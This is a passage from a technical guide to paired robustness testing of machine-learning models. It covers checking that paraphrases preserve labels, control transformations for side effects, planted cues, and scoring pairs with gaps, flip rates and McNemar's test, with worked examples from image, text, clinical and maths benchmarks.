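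Faghih and colleagues tested a second judge for GSM8K. Requiring GPT-5 to approve each paraphrase as well reduced the average number per question from 8.44 to 7.30, or about 14%. Using GPT-5.4-mini instead reduced it to 4.37, or about 48%. Agreement with the human reviewers rose to about 97.7%, and the paper's main conclusions held. But the two added judges clearly applied different standards, and all three judges came from OpenAI, so they may make the same mistakes.

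### What strict filtering leaves behind

A judge that rejects half of the candidates may be removing bad paraphrases or just ones worded very differently from the original. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared models that paraphrased TruthfulQA questions. Qwen3-4B kept the meaning in 98.3% of cases but tended to produce near copies, with only 3% of its paraphrases counted as highly varied. For Qwen2.5-3B, 74% were highly varied but only 64.7% kept the meaning. DeepSeek-V3 did well on both measures, at 55% and 96.4%, though it also judged whether the meaning was kept.

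A slightly stricter check can reject many more good test items. *VeRA* (2026), which generates variants of maths problems, tested whether a language-model judge could tell a proposed answer from altered ones in five trials. It calibrated the check on 50 problems that people had also judged. Requiring four correct verdicts out of five let through one bad problem and rejected three good ones, while requiring all five let through no bad problems but rejected 14 good ones.

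The examples that pass the filter are unlikely to be a random sample. A long question with several conditions gives a judge more to object to, so a strict filter probably favours short questions and mild rewordings. A small gap on those is weak evidence about larger changes. Faghih and colleagues accordingly describe their instability measurements as lower bounds. That holds only if the remaining labels are right, because wrong labels raise measured instability.

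### Clinical questions

In medicine, changing one word can reverse the meaning, as in "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain." Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, warn that automatic similarity measures may still score these two sentences as close. Their rewriting instructions therefore prohibited changes to numbers, units, negation, timing, left and right, severity, drugs or doses.

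They took 200 multiple-choice questions from two medical collections and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each in ten ways, such as expanding abbreviations or replacing clinical terms with everyday language. Three entailment models, one adapted to medical text, checked the 2,000 rewrites. A rewrite passed if at least two models gave entailment a probability of 0.85 or more in both directions, and 1,776 did. Two language models and a clinician then reviewed these independently. The language models rejected 23, but the clinician reinstated 8 of those on a second look, leaving 1,761.

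The clinician rejected only 15 of the 1,776 rewrites, or 0.8%. The 16 models changed their answers on an average of 7% to 17% of the final rewrites, depending on the model and collection. To explain that many changes, label errors that the clinician missed would have to be many times more common than those the clinician caught. But only one clinician reviewed the rewrites, so we can't tell how often another would have disagreed. The clinician also didn't review the 224 rewrites that the entailment models had rejected, so some good ones may have been lost.

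Rephrasing the question itself and switching to everyday language tended to change the models' answers most. These rewrites can also lose a detail more easily, for example if "unstable angina" became "chest pain", so they need the closest review.

In their 2020 audit, Morris and colleagues found that 38% of automatic edits introduced grammatical errors. Alkaeed and colleagues also misquote this result, reporting that 38% of the edits altered the meaning.

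### How bad labels create a false gap

The cost of bad labels is easy to calculate for a task with two classes. Let a be the model's accuracy on the original set, and e the share of edits that reverse the correct label without the tester noticing. Suppose the edit doesn't otherwise affect the model, so it is still right about the true label with probability a. On the reversed examples, the tester marks its correct answers wrong and its wrong answers right. Measured accuracy on the transformed set is

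(1 − e)a + e(1 − a) = a − e(2a − 1)

and the false gap is therefore e(2a − 1). With a = 0.87 and e = 0.03, that is 0.03 × 0.74, or 2.2 points. In a set of 1,000 pairs, 30 labels would be reversed. The model would answer about 26 of those correctly and lose the credit, and answer about 4 wrongly and gain it, for a net loss of 22.

The formula assumes that reversed labels are equally common among the examples the model gets right and those it gets wrong. If all 30 fell on examples it gets right, the false gap would be the full 3 points. In tasks with many possible answers, a model's wrong answer rarely matches the outdated label, so the false gap is closer to e × a.

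That makes 92.4% agreement on GSM8K less reassuring. If the disputed 7.6% were all accepted paraphrases with changed answers, a model with 94% accuracy would appear to lose up to about 7 points because of wrong labels alone, more than the 4.3-point average fall that Faghih and colleagues report for GPT-4.1. The actual error is probably much smaller, because two questions can differ slightly and still have the same answer.

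Finding no errors in a small sample also doesn't show that the full set has none. If the true error rate is e, the chance of finding no errors in 200 randomly chosen pairs is (1 − e)²⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when e is about 1.5%, so a tester who finds none can rule out only higher rates at 95% confidence. At 87% accuracy, an error rate of 1.5% would produce a false gap of 1.1 points. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of pairs checked, so lowering it to 0.5% takes about 600 pairs. After 20 clean checks, the number Hort and colleagues aimed for, a transformation could still be breaking 14% of functions. Each transformation needs its own sample, because finding no errors with a safe edit is not evidence that a risky one preserves labels.

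### Dropping failed pairs

Reviewers should not see the model's answers. If they check only the pairs where the model went from right to wrong, they will remove bad labels that enlarge the gap and leave those that shrink it. *EST-PRM* (2026), a test of models that grade the individual steps of maths solutions, had three annotators review 500 altered solutions without seeing the type of edit or the models' scores. For an edit that inflates the number of steps, the final answer survived in 99.2% of cases and the reasoning in 96.4%. The second figure is the relevant one here, because these models grade the reasoning. The researchers excluded invalid solutions from the final analysis and reported that 4,687 of 5,000 remained.

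When a transformed item fails the label check, the tester should remove both it and the original. Suppose the film-review model that uses the meaning of the words makes 20 errors on 100 reviews, all on sarcastic ones. A rewriting tool changes the labels of 10 of these 20 reviews, and the tester removes only the rewritten versions. Accuracy is then 80 out of 100 on the original set and 80 out of 90, or 89%, on the transformed set, so the model seems to improve by 9 points. If the tester removes the originals too, the model scores 89% on both sets.

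Dropping whole pairs can still distort the result if most of the failures are in one class. Suppose the tool also spoils 20 of the 40 positive reviews that contain exclamation marks, and the tester drops those pairs from the original hundred. The model that relies only on the marks now scores 60 out of 80, or 75%, on the original set and 50 out of 80, or 62.5%, with the marks deleted. Its gap shrinks from 30 points to 12.5, although the model hasn't changed. The tester should report how many pairs were dropped, from which class, and how many contained the cue.

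## Separating the cue's effect from side effects

Deleting the exclamation mark from "I loved it!" keeps the label correct but leaves the sentence without closing punctuation. If accuracy falls after a tester does this to every review, the model may have relied on exclamation marks, or it may just handle unpunctuated text badly. An off-target change is anything a transformation alters besides the intended cue.

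The tester can easily fix this case by replacing each exclamation mark with a full stop. The side effects of other transformations are harder to remove. A program that pastes an object onto a new background leaves rough edges, a language model that rewords a review tends to correct its spelling, and a new version of a maths problem may be harder than the old one. When a test compares two cues, one edit may also be stronger than the other.

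Unintended changes can shrink the gap between original and transformed test scores as well as enlarge it. If rewording also corrects spelling, it may make the transformed reviews easier to classify and offset part of the loss from the missing cue. Ravuru and Srivastava treat their measured effects as upper limits because their edits changed more than the named cue, but this is right only if the other changes shifted the model's answers in the same direction as the change to the cue.

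### Comparing with a control transformation

A control transformation has the same side effects as the main one but leaves the suspected cue informative. The tester compares accuracy on the two transformed test sets, so the side effects they share cancel out.

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, used such a control to measure how much image classifiers rely on backgrounds. They sorted photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, into nine broad classes such as dog, bird, fish and vehicle. A program cut out the main object in each test photograph and pasted it onto the background of another photograph. In Mixed-Same, the new background came from the same class, so a dog might move from one lawn to another. In Mixed-Rand, it came from a randomly chosen class, so a dog might appear underwater. Both sets contain pasted objects, but the background reliably matches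 the label only in Mixed-Same.

The total fall in accuracy then splits into two parts:

original − Mixed-Rand = (original − Mixed-Same) + (Mixed-Same − Mixed-Rand)

The first bracket is mainly the effect of cutting and pasting. The second is the effect of the background's class, labeled "background gap" in the table. Some models were trained on all of ImageNet and others only on its images of the nine classes.

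| Model | Training images | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Nine classes | 86.7% | 76.2% | 54.2% | 22.0 |
| ShuffleNet | Nine classes | 95.7% | 86.7% | 69.4% | 17.3 |
| ResNet-50 | Nine classes | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 |
| MobileNet-v3 | All of ImageNet | 91.0% | 69.7% | 56.1% | 13.6 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | All of ImageNet | 95.6% | 79.7% | 67.8% | 11.9 |
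| ResNet-50 | All of ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 |

These models date from 2012 to 2019, so the figures are dated, but the two ResNet-50 rows show why the control matters. The two versions lost almost the same amount of accuracy between the original photographs and Mixed-Rand, 20.7 and 19.9 points. Without Mixed-Same, a tester would have concluded that they relied on backgrounds about equally. But the background accounts for 14.3 points of the first drop and only 6.0 of the second, most of which came from the pasting. Xiao and colleagues tested whether ImageNet's larger number of classes and images explained the difference, but found that neither mattered much.

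"Noise or Signal" does not use the control for every result. It reports that classifiers trained on the original images need the background to classify about 35% of images correctly. The figure counts every image a model got right in the original photograph and wrong in Mixed-Rand, so it includes failures caused by the pasting.

Mixed-Same is not a perfect control either. A dog cut from one lawn will probably suit the light and scale of another lawn better than those of a seabed, so Mixed-Rand images may look less natural as well as having a less helpful background. This could make the background gap too large. Xiao and colleagues also note that the cut-outs can carry traces of the old background. In Mixed-Rand, those traces still point to the correct class, which would make the gap slightly too small. The researchers removed the worst cut-outs from the test set by hand.

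They also had to fill the holes that the original objects left in the backgrounds. They repeated a strip of the surrounding scene instead of using a model trained to complete pictures, because such a model might fill a gap in a flower with an insect, and "insect" was one of the nine classes. *Background Invariance Testing According to Semantic Proximity*, by Liao and Chen, shows generated backgrounds with a fish in the sea and an insect on a flower. A picture with such a background has two defensible labels, so the unintended object also undermines the original label. Liao and Chen went back to cutting and pasting, with blended edges.

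### Changing the cue by degrees

A tester can also make several transformed sets that have the same side effects but differ in how strongly the cue misleads. Accuracy should be equally low on all of them if only the side effects matter, but should fall as the cue becomes more misleading if the cue matters too.

For the film reviews, the tester could make three test sets by removing all the exclamation marks and adding marks back to 50 reviews, chosen so that the presence or absence of marks matches the label on 80, 66 or 50 of the 100 reviews. The model that looks only for marks would score 80%, 66% and 50%. A model that was only disturbed by the editing would score about the same on all three. Deleting a quarter, then half, then all of the marks would be a worse design, because the side effects would grow along with the change in the cue.

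Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, applied this idea to backgrounds in a test called ImageNet-OOC1k. They removed the main objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, filled the holes under human supervision, and built a library of 12,321 cut-out objects to paste in. They used ten existing classifiers to measure how unrelated an object and a background were. A classifier's last layer holds a list of numbers for each class, and classes that look alike tend to have similar lists. They compared these lists and averaged the results over the ten classifiers to get a distance between every two classes, so that other birds count as near to a background that originally held a hen.

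The main experiment used about 954,000 pasted images. Bersch and colleagues chose each object's size and position at random, regardless of how closely the object and background were related, so the pasting itself should have lowered accuracy by about the same amount for related and unrelated pairs. Accuracy fell steadily as the object and background became less related, and across 35 models it was about 9 to 19 points lower for the least related group of classes than for the most related.

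All the models did better on the original photographs than on even the nearest group, but Bersch and colleagues don't include that drop in their figure of 9 to 19 points. Images in the nearest group have already gone through scaling and pasting, and the group pools objects from the 25 classes closest to the background's own. The drop from the originals therefore combines the effect of pasting with the effect of some mismatch between object and background, and the experiment can't separate the two. Because the figure leaves out this initial mismatch, it probably understates how much an unrelated background hurts performance.

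The argument depends on the side effects being equal at all distances, so Bersch and colleagues checked 18 properties of the images, including the object's size, position and outline. None had a correlation with distance larger than 0.027. The area of the box around the object contributed most to the average fall of 14.5 points, accounting for about 0.4 points.

The choice of objects mattered more. Some cut-outs are harder to recognise than others, and the harder ones may have ended up at greater distances more often. Adjusting for this, and for background, size and position, reduced the average fall from 14.5 to 9.9 points. In a separate sample of 30,000 images, also adjusting for visible differences at the object's edge barely changed the trend. The trend remained in every model.

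Distant pairs may also match less well in lighting or perspective, and the study could not rule this out. The test is also somewhat circular, because the distances come from classifiers much like the ones being tested. Accuracy also fell with distance when the distances came from image models whose original training did not use ImageNet's labels, but distances based on word meanings or on a dictionary's hierarchy of categories gave differently shaped curves. The result therefore concerns the kind of visual similarity that classifiers learn. It is also an average over backgrounds, and for some of them, mostly scenes of human surroundings, accuracy rose with distance.

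That variation is a reason to look at the whole curve as well as its end points. When Liao and Chen arranged test results by how closely each new background was related to the original picture, four models with the same accuracy and worst-case accuracy showed visibly different patterns.

### Rewriting twice

Language models tend to make unrequested changes when they rewrite a text. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, even when told to change only one named attribute. They therefore rewrite each text twice and compare the two rewrites with each other, leaving out the original.

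They developed the method for reward models. Let W be the attribute of interest, equal to 1 if a text has it and 0 if not, and let R be the reward model's score. Re(y, w) is the rewrite of text y that gives the attribute the value w. For a text that starts with W = 1, the estimated effect of the attribute is

R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

and for one that starts with W = 0 it is

R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

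Each difference compares a text that has the attribute with one that lacks it, and the language model has processed both. The final estimate is the average of these differences over all the texts.

In one experiment, the attribute was whether a film review begins with a vowel, which should not affect its score. The researchers added typos only to the reviews that did begin with one. For one of these, a reward model gave the following scores:

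| Version | Opening words | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "It wsa great to see smoe" | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| First rewrite | "Great to see some" | No | No | −5.6 |
| Second rewrite | "It was great to see some" | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that an initial vowel has an effect of −2 points. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct answer, zero. Across the whole collection, the single-rewrite estimate moved further below zero as the researchers misspelt more words, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

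They also used the method to test whether a review's length affected a sentiment classifier's predictions. They selected reviews so that the long ones were increasingly positive. A plain comparison of long and short reviews then showed a growing effect of length, although the classifier hadn't changed. The double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero, and the single-rewrite estimate drifted slightly below it.

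Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the right answer on average under two assumptions:

- The side effects of rewriting do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. GPT-4o must be as likely to fix typos when it adds the attribute as when it removes it.
- The score is a sum, a + b, where a depends on the attribute and on everything that rewriting leaves alone, and b depends on what rewriting may alter, such as spelling. The two parts must not interact.

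The difference between the two rewrites is (a₁ + b) − (a₀ + b′), where a₁ and a₀ are the values of a with and without the attribute. Because b and b′ have the same average, they cancel on average and leave a₁ − a₀.

The assumption about direction would fail if a language model added bullet points when asked to make answers longer and removed them when asked to make answers shorter. Only the longer version in each pair would then have bullet points. If the reward model gives higher scores to answers with bullet points, the estimated effect of length would include the effect of the bullet points.

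Additivity can fail even when rewriting has the same side effects in both directions. Suppose positive sentiment raises a score by 1 point in a badly spelt review and by 3 points in a well-spelt one. If rewriting corrects the spelling in both versions, the estimate will be 3 points, even for a collection of badly spelt reviews, where the true effect is 1 point.

The attribute also has to make sense for the text. Reber and colleagues give the example of a neutral question about folding clothes. After two rewrites for sentiment, the clothes in the question were "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". For texts like this, the method measures the effect of an exaggerated attribute that the originals did not have.

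To use the method in a paired test, the tester would have a language model remove the cue from every example and then restore it where it had been. The tester would then compare the classifier's accuracy on the two rewritten sets, using the set with the restored cue as a control transformation. However, accuracy fits the additivity assumption less well than a score does. Correcting a few typos may not change a confident prediction but may reverse one that is nearly even, so the same side effect can change the prediction for one version of an example and not the other. It would be safer to compare the classifier's scores for each label as well.

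### Planting a cue

A tester can check the test itself by applying it to a model known to depend on a cue. The tester plants a cue in the training data, trains a model on that data, and sees whether the test detects the dependence.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* to evaluate tools that explain a model's predictions, for example by highlighting the parts of an image that mattered most. One task was to estimate age from hand X-rays. They pasted a hospital's tag onto the training images of children who had not reached puberty. In other versions, they used a pattern of stripes or a blurred background instead of the tag.

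Planting a cue does not guarantee that a model will learn it, as the Dog-Clock pairing in the audio experiments showed. Adebayo and colleagues therefore measured each model's dependence with what they call a spurious score:

P(f(x + c) = j | f(x) ≠ j)

Here f is the model, c is the cue and j is the class it accompanied in training. Among the images that the model first places in another class, the score is the share that it places in class j after the tester adds the cue. The model that relies only on exclamation marks would score 1, because it labels all 50 unmarked reviews negative and would label each one positive if the tester added a mark. The model that uses the meaning of the words would score 0.

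Adebayo and colleagues counted models above 0.85 as dependent on the cue, and models below 0.1 for every planted cue and class as normal. Having both kinds let them check the tools for false alarms as well as missed cues. When the user knew what to look for, several tools picked out the tag and the stripes but did worse with the blur. When the user did not know the cue, no tool reliably showed that anything was wrong. Some highlighting methods also pointed to a cue in models that did not use it.

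A paired test needs the same two checks. For the film reviews, the tester could train one model on reviews with exclamation marks on 95% of the positive examples and 5% of the negative ones, and a second model on the same reviews with the marks assigned by coin toss. The planned transformation should produce a large gap between the first model's scores on the original and transformed reviews. The second model had no link between marks and labels to learn, so any gap between its scores must come from side effects or chance.

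Such a success may not carry over to weaker cues. Most natural cues are less obvious than a tag on every X-ray of one age group, and Adebayo and colleagues compared only models at the two extremes. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) varied the strength of the planted cue. The researchers added a small patch to different shares of the dog pictures in CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and trained a new model each time. They put the same patch on test pictures of ships. As the share of patched dogs in training rose, accuracy fell on the patched ships and on test pictures of dogs without the patch. A tester could use a series like this to find the weakest dependence that a planned test can detect.

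*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) planted a more natural cue, the view (the direction of the X-ray). Its classifiers learned to detect effusion, or fluid around the lungs, from training data in which the view was correlated with the diagnosis. They were then tested on generated versions of the X-rays with the view changed. Under the strongest bias, the diagnosis changed at a rate of 0.593. Including images with the view changed in the training data reduced this to 0.115, which the paper describes as near the level for unbiased data. Since the rate is above zero even with unbiased data, some changes in diagnosis may come from imperfections in the generated images.

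### Unfamiliar inputs as a rival explanation

Almost all transformations have the side effect of making the altered examples look less like the training data. In their work on fake speech, Rubio and colleagues distinguish this effect from reliance on a cue. Unfamiliar recordings lower the performance of almost any detector, so a drop in performance doesn't by itself show that the detector learned the wrong features. A misleading cue causes a selective failure, which appears when the relationship between the cue and the labels differs from the one in training.

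*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of how much harm unfamiliar wording can do when no cue is involved. The researchers tested whether the internal activity of ten open language models, with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, distinguishes true statements from false ones, and whether it still does when the wording changes. Their linear and non-linear probes are small classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input and predict whether the statement it has just processed is true. They also used a third method, asking the model directly and measuring the probability of its answer. In all, they analysed more than 2,000 probes on four collections of statements and questions.

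The transformations included one to five typos, stray punctuation marks every 5 to 25 characters, unusual word order in the style of the *Star Wars* character Yoda, and translation into French and Spanish. To measure how unfamiliar the results were, Haller and colleagues used perplexity. For a text of N tokens (words or parts of words) u₁ to u_N, it is

exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁))

where P is the probability that the language model gives to each token after seeing the earlier ones. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among ten equally likely tokens. For one model family with public training data, the researchers confirmed that statements with higher perplexity contained word sequences that were rarer in that data.

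They scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement receives a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, where guessing gives 0.5. On the simplest collection, all three methods started at 0.96 or better with Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta. The AUC fell as perplexity rose. To compare models and collections, Haller and colleagues fitted a line through these results, and a steeper downward slope means less robustness:

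| Non-linear probe | Slope |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, simple true-or-false statements | −0.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, OpenBookQA (science questions) | −0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU (exam questions) | −1.76 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, simple true-or-false statements | −1.53 |
| Gemma 3 4B, simple true-or-false statements | −0.07 |

The paper calls its slopes standardised but reports values below −1, which are impossible for a slope with one predictor that is standardised in the usual sense. The slopes are therefore safer to read as a ranking than as exact sizes. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, the decline was about as steep on the questions the model answered correctly as on the full set.

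The researchers retrained the probes on each transformed version, so the decline does not come from a mismatch between training and test text. A misleading cue doesn't explain it either, because true and false statements received the same kinds of typos. Performance can therefore fall after an edit even when a probe doesn't rely on a cue. Five typos make a sentence less familiar and also destroy some of its information, and this experiment can't separate how much each effect contributed to the decline.

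Equal perplexity in the original and transformed texts does not rule out side effects either. Translation left perplexity roughly unchanged but lowered the AUC more than perplexity would predict. A control transformation that raises perplexity by the same amount is a better check, but it also misses side effects that perplexity does not measure.

A stronger approach is to make the misleading version from elements that are common in the training data. Rahman and colleagues did this with opposite-class variable names, so unfamiliar names can't explain why the models' scores fell.

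The pattern of errors also helps separate the cue's effect from side effects. If the film-review model relies on exclamation marks, deleting them and adding them everywhere cause errors on opposite classes. Unfamiliar text might also push a model towards one answer. If the model defaults to "negative" when its confidence is low, for example, both edits would cause errors on positive reviews.

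## Scoring the pairs

After running the model on both versions of every example, the tester sorts the pairs by whether each answer was right. Suppose Model A gives these results on 1,000 pairs:

| | Right on transformed version | Wrong on transformed version |
|---|---|---|
| Right on original | 780 | 90 |
| Wrong on original | 50 | 80 |

The main measures all come from these four counts:

- Accuracy on the original set is (780 + 90) / 1,000 = 87.0%.
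- Accuracy on the transformed set is (780 + 50) / 1,000 = 83.0%.
- The gap is 4.0 points, which is also (90 − 50) / 1,000.
- Correctness flips make up (90 + 50) / 1,000 = 14.0% of pairs.
- Strict accuracy, the share of examples answered correctly in every version, is 780 / 1,000 = 78.0%.
- Of the 870 examples that the model first answered correctly, it fails on the transformed version of 90, or 10.3%.

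The 10.3% is easy to misread because it includes the losses but not the 50 gains. It can never be negative, so a model whose answers only fluctuate will appear to get worse. The vulnerability-repair experiment described earlier has the same limitation because it included only cases the models had already solved.

The grading rule also has to work equally well on both versions. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the rule that extracts the final answer from a model's output, and one model's accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems went from 23.2% to 56.6%. If an edit leads a model to phrase its answers differently, the extraction rule can produce flips even though the answers are the same.

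### Testing whether the gap is due to chance

If the transformation has no overall effect on accuracy, a flip is as likely to go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Model A's 140 flips should then split roughly 70 to 70, like tosses of a fair coin, but they split 90 to 50. McNemar's test measures how surprising such a split is. Let b be the number of pairs right only on the original and c the number right only on the transformed version:

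χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = 40² / 140 = 11.4

Chance alone would give a value this large about 0.07% of the time (p ≈ 0.0007). The formula omits the 860 pairs with the same grade on both versions because they provide no information about a difference. Some researchers subtract 1 from the difference between b and c before squaring, as in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026). For Model A, this correction gives 10.9 and a p-value of about 0.001.

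The formula is a poor approximation when there are few flips. The software library *evalci* (2026) switches to exact coin-toss probabilities below 25 flips. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) includes a comparison of two methods on 20 problems. Only the first method succeeds on eight of them, and only the second succeeds on one. The exact p-value for this 8-to-1 split is 0.039, while the uncorrected formula gives 0.020.

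These p-values count surprising splits in either direction. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) uses a one-sided version because it tests only for a loss of accuracy. The one-sided test roughly halves the p-value, and a tester can justify using it by writing down the expected direction before running the model.

A confidence interval is more informative than a p-value, because it shows how large the gap might be. For N pairs, the standard error of the gap is

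√(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N

which is 1.18 points for Model A. The 95% interval is 4.0 ± 1.96 × 1.18, or about 1.7 to 6.3 points. If the tester ignored the pairing and treated the two sets as separate samples, the standard error would be

√(0.87 × 0.13/1,000 + 0.83 × 0.17/1,000)

or 1.59 points, and the interval would widen to about 0.9 to 7.1. Examples that are hard in one version are usually hard in the other, and using the same examples in both sets removes much of that variation. To get the narrower interval from unrelated examples, the tester would need about 1,840 in each set.

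The interval covers only the uncertainty from having a limited number of examples. It doesn't cover side effects or faulty labels, which could account for part of the 4 points.

### The same number of flips with no gap

Model B has the same original accuracy as Model A and the same number of flips, but its gains and losses cancel out:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on both | 780 | 800 |
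| Right only on original | 90 | 70 |
| Right only on transformed | 50 | 70 |
| Wrong on both | 80 | 60 |
| Original accuracy | 87.0% | 87.0% |
| Transformed accuracy | 83.0% | 87.0% |
| Gap (95% interval) | 4.0 (1.7 to 6.3) | 0.0 (−2.3 to 2.3) |
| Correctness flips | 14.0% | 14.0% |
| Strict accuracy | 78.0% | 80.0% |
| Failures among examples first right | 10.3% | 8.0% |

Results like Model B's are common when two sets of answers come from similar sources. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between language models and copies compressed to use less memory. In 145 of these, the copy had exactly the same accuracy as the original, but in 128 of the 145 the two models answered different sets of questions correctly.

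The gap is the better measure for a developer who wants to know how much accuracy a model would lose without the cue. If a film website's users rarely type exclamation marks, the developer needs to know how many more reviews the model will misclassify, and they can't work that out from the 14%. The flips matter more when each result is important on its own. If rewording a patient's notes turns a correct diagnosis into a wrong one, that patient is still misdiagnosed, even if the same rewording corrects someone else's diagnosis.

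A gap of zero doesn't rule out reliance on a cue either, so the tester should look at each class separately. Suppose Model B was tested on 500 positive and 500 negative reviews, and all 70 losses were on positive reviews and all 70 gains on negative ones. Deleting the exclamation marks then lowers accuracy by 14 points on positive reviews and raises it by 14 on negative ones. All 140 changed answers went from "positive" to "negative", whereas random fluctuation would have produced changes in both directions.

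The accuracy gap can miss a model's reliance on exclamation marks when the marks are equally common in both classes of the test set, because they then cause as many errors as they prevent. McNemar's test on the predicted labels would detect the reliance, with 140 labels changing in one direction and none in the other.

### Changed labels and changed scores

With two classes, every changed answer is a correctness flip, but with more classes a model can also move from one wrong label to another. If Model A did this on 30 of the 80 examples it got wrong both times, its predicted label would have changed on 17% of pairs, although only 14% were correctness flips. The extra changes can be useful evidence if the wrong answers move away from the label that the cue favours.

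Scores can also change when the label doesn't. If the probability of "positive" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the answer is still "positive". In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the gendered words in 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses, then asked Qwen3-32B, an open language model, for each person's profession. The swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase of similar length did. But swapping from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 on average, with a p-value far below one in a billion.

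That shift is consistent but small compared with the variation in log-odds between biographies, which had a standard deviation of about 15 to 20. Very few biographies were close enough to the boundary for a shift of 0.5 to change the answer. The shift would matter more on a set with many borderline cases, or if someone used the scores to rank candidates.

The average change in the correct label's score is the counterpart of the gap, because rises and falls cancel. A measure of the size of each change, regardless of direction, is the counterpart of the flip rate. Yang and colleagues recommend Jensen–Shannon divergence for this. If P and Q are the model's probabilities for the possible labels on the two versions, and M is the average of P and Q, the divergence is

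½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M)

The distance between the model's predicted probabilities for the original and transformed inputs is zero if the probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. In simulations, this measure detected moderate effects that tests based on flip rates almost always missed. But any change in the probabilities, even a random one, makes it greater than zero, so it means little without a baseline. It also requires access to the model's probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

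### Paraphrases of factual and mathematical questions

Faghih and colleagues measured both kinds of change on their paraphrased questions, with 13 models and four datasets. Average accuracy usually moved by 0 to 5 points, and the largest change was a fall of 7.3. They also compared the grade of each original answer with the most common grade across the paraphrases, and found that up to 23% of questions changed. In up to 47% of paraphrase sets, the model's answers received conflicting grades. These are some of their results:

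| Model and questions | Original accuracy | Average accuracy on paraphrases | Most common grade differs from original | Sets with conflicting grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | 94.0% | 89.7% | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3% | 37.4% | 13.9% | 29.7% |
| Qwen-3 1.7B, TruthfulQA | 16.9% | 18.3% | 23.1% | 39.2% |
| Qwen-3 0.6B, GSM8K | 62.7% | 58.3% | 17.7% | 47.6% |
| Qwen-3 0.6B, MATH-500 | 58.9% | 55.4% | 23.3% | 27.1% |

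The 23.1% for Qwen-3 1.7B resembles Model B's result. The published percentages imply that, going by the most common grade, the model lost 22 of 385 questions and gained 22, so its accuracy by that measure did not change. Those 44 questions are only 11.4% of the total. The factual datasets also had a "not attempted" grade, and the other 45 changes were between that and "incorrect". The 23.3% on MATH-500 consists entirely of correctness flips, with 18 losses and 12 gains among 129 questions. The gap is 4.7 points, slightly more than Model A's, but with so few questions the 95% interval runs from about −3.6 to 12.9.

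Using the most common grade also hides occasional failures. If a model fails on two of a question's eight paraphrases, the question still counts as correct. On GSM8K, GPT-4.1's average accuracy fell by 4.3 points, but its accuracy fell by only 0.4 points when each question was scored by its most common grade. This scoring protects the result against an occasional faulty paraphrase, but it understates the risk of a wrong answer for someone who asks the question only once.

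The share of conflicting sets depends on how many paraphrases each set contains. If each of eight paraphrases had an independent 5% chance of receiving a different grade from the original, 34% of sets would contain a conflict. For the same reason, strict accuracy falls as the tester adds versions. GPT-4.1 answered 76.3% of the original TruthfulQA questions correctly, but only 58.5% correctly in every version. A tester who reports either measure should therefore state the number of versions.

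Faghih and colleagues also report that GPT-4.1 answered 85.7% of the TruthfulQA questions correctly in at least one version, and treat this as an estimate of the knowledge that is stored in the model but can't always be retrieved. They argue that a lucky guess is unlikely when the model must write its own answer. That argument doesn't apply to a classifier with two labels, because random guessing on eight versions would be right at least once 99.6% of the time.

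### How much would change anyway

Many language models generate each word partly at random, so their answers can change even when the question doesn't. To measure this, the tester runs the original set twice and counts the flips, or examples whose grade changes between runs, then does the same with the transformed set. If the model has probability p of answering an example correctly, its grade will differ between two runs with probability 2p(1 − p). For example, if a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 200 examples correctly and always gives the same answers to the other 800, about 100 grades will flip.

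Let q be the probability of a correct answer on the transformed version. If the runs are independent, the expected flip rate between the two versions is the average over all examples of

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first two terms on the right add up to the average of the two rerun flip rates, and the last term is what the transformation adds. If rerunning Model B on either set changes 10% of its grades, then 10 points of its 14% flip rate are due to random sampling and 4 points to the transformation. The transformation could have added those 4 points by reversing the grade on 40 of the 1,000 examples, or by raising or lowering the probability of a correct answer by 20 points on every example.

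Repeated runs measure only part of the uncertainty in the gap. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates prediction noise, which comes from generating different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Even if Model B always gave the same answers and so had no prediction noise, its gap would still be uncertain by 2.3 points in either direction, because another 1,000 examples would give a somewhat different result.

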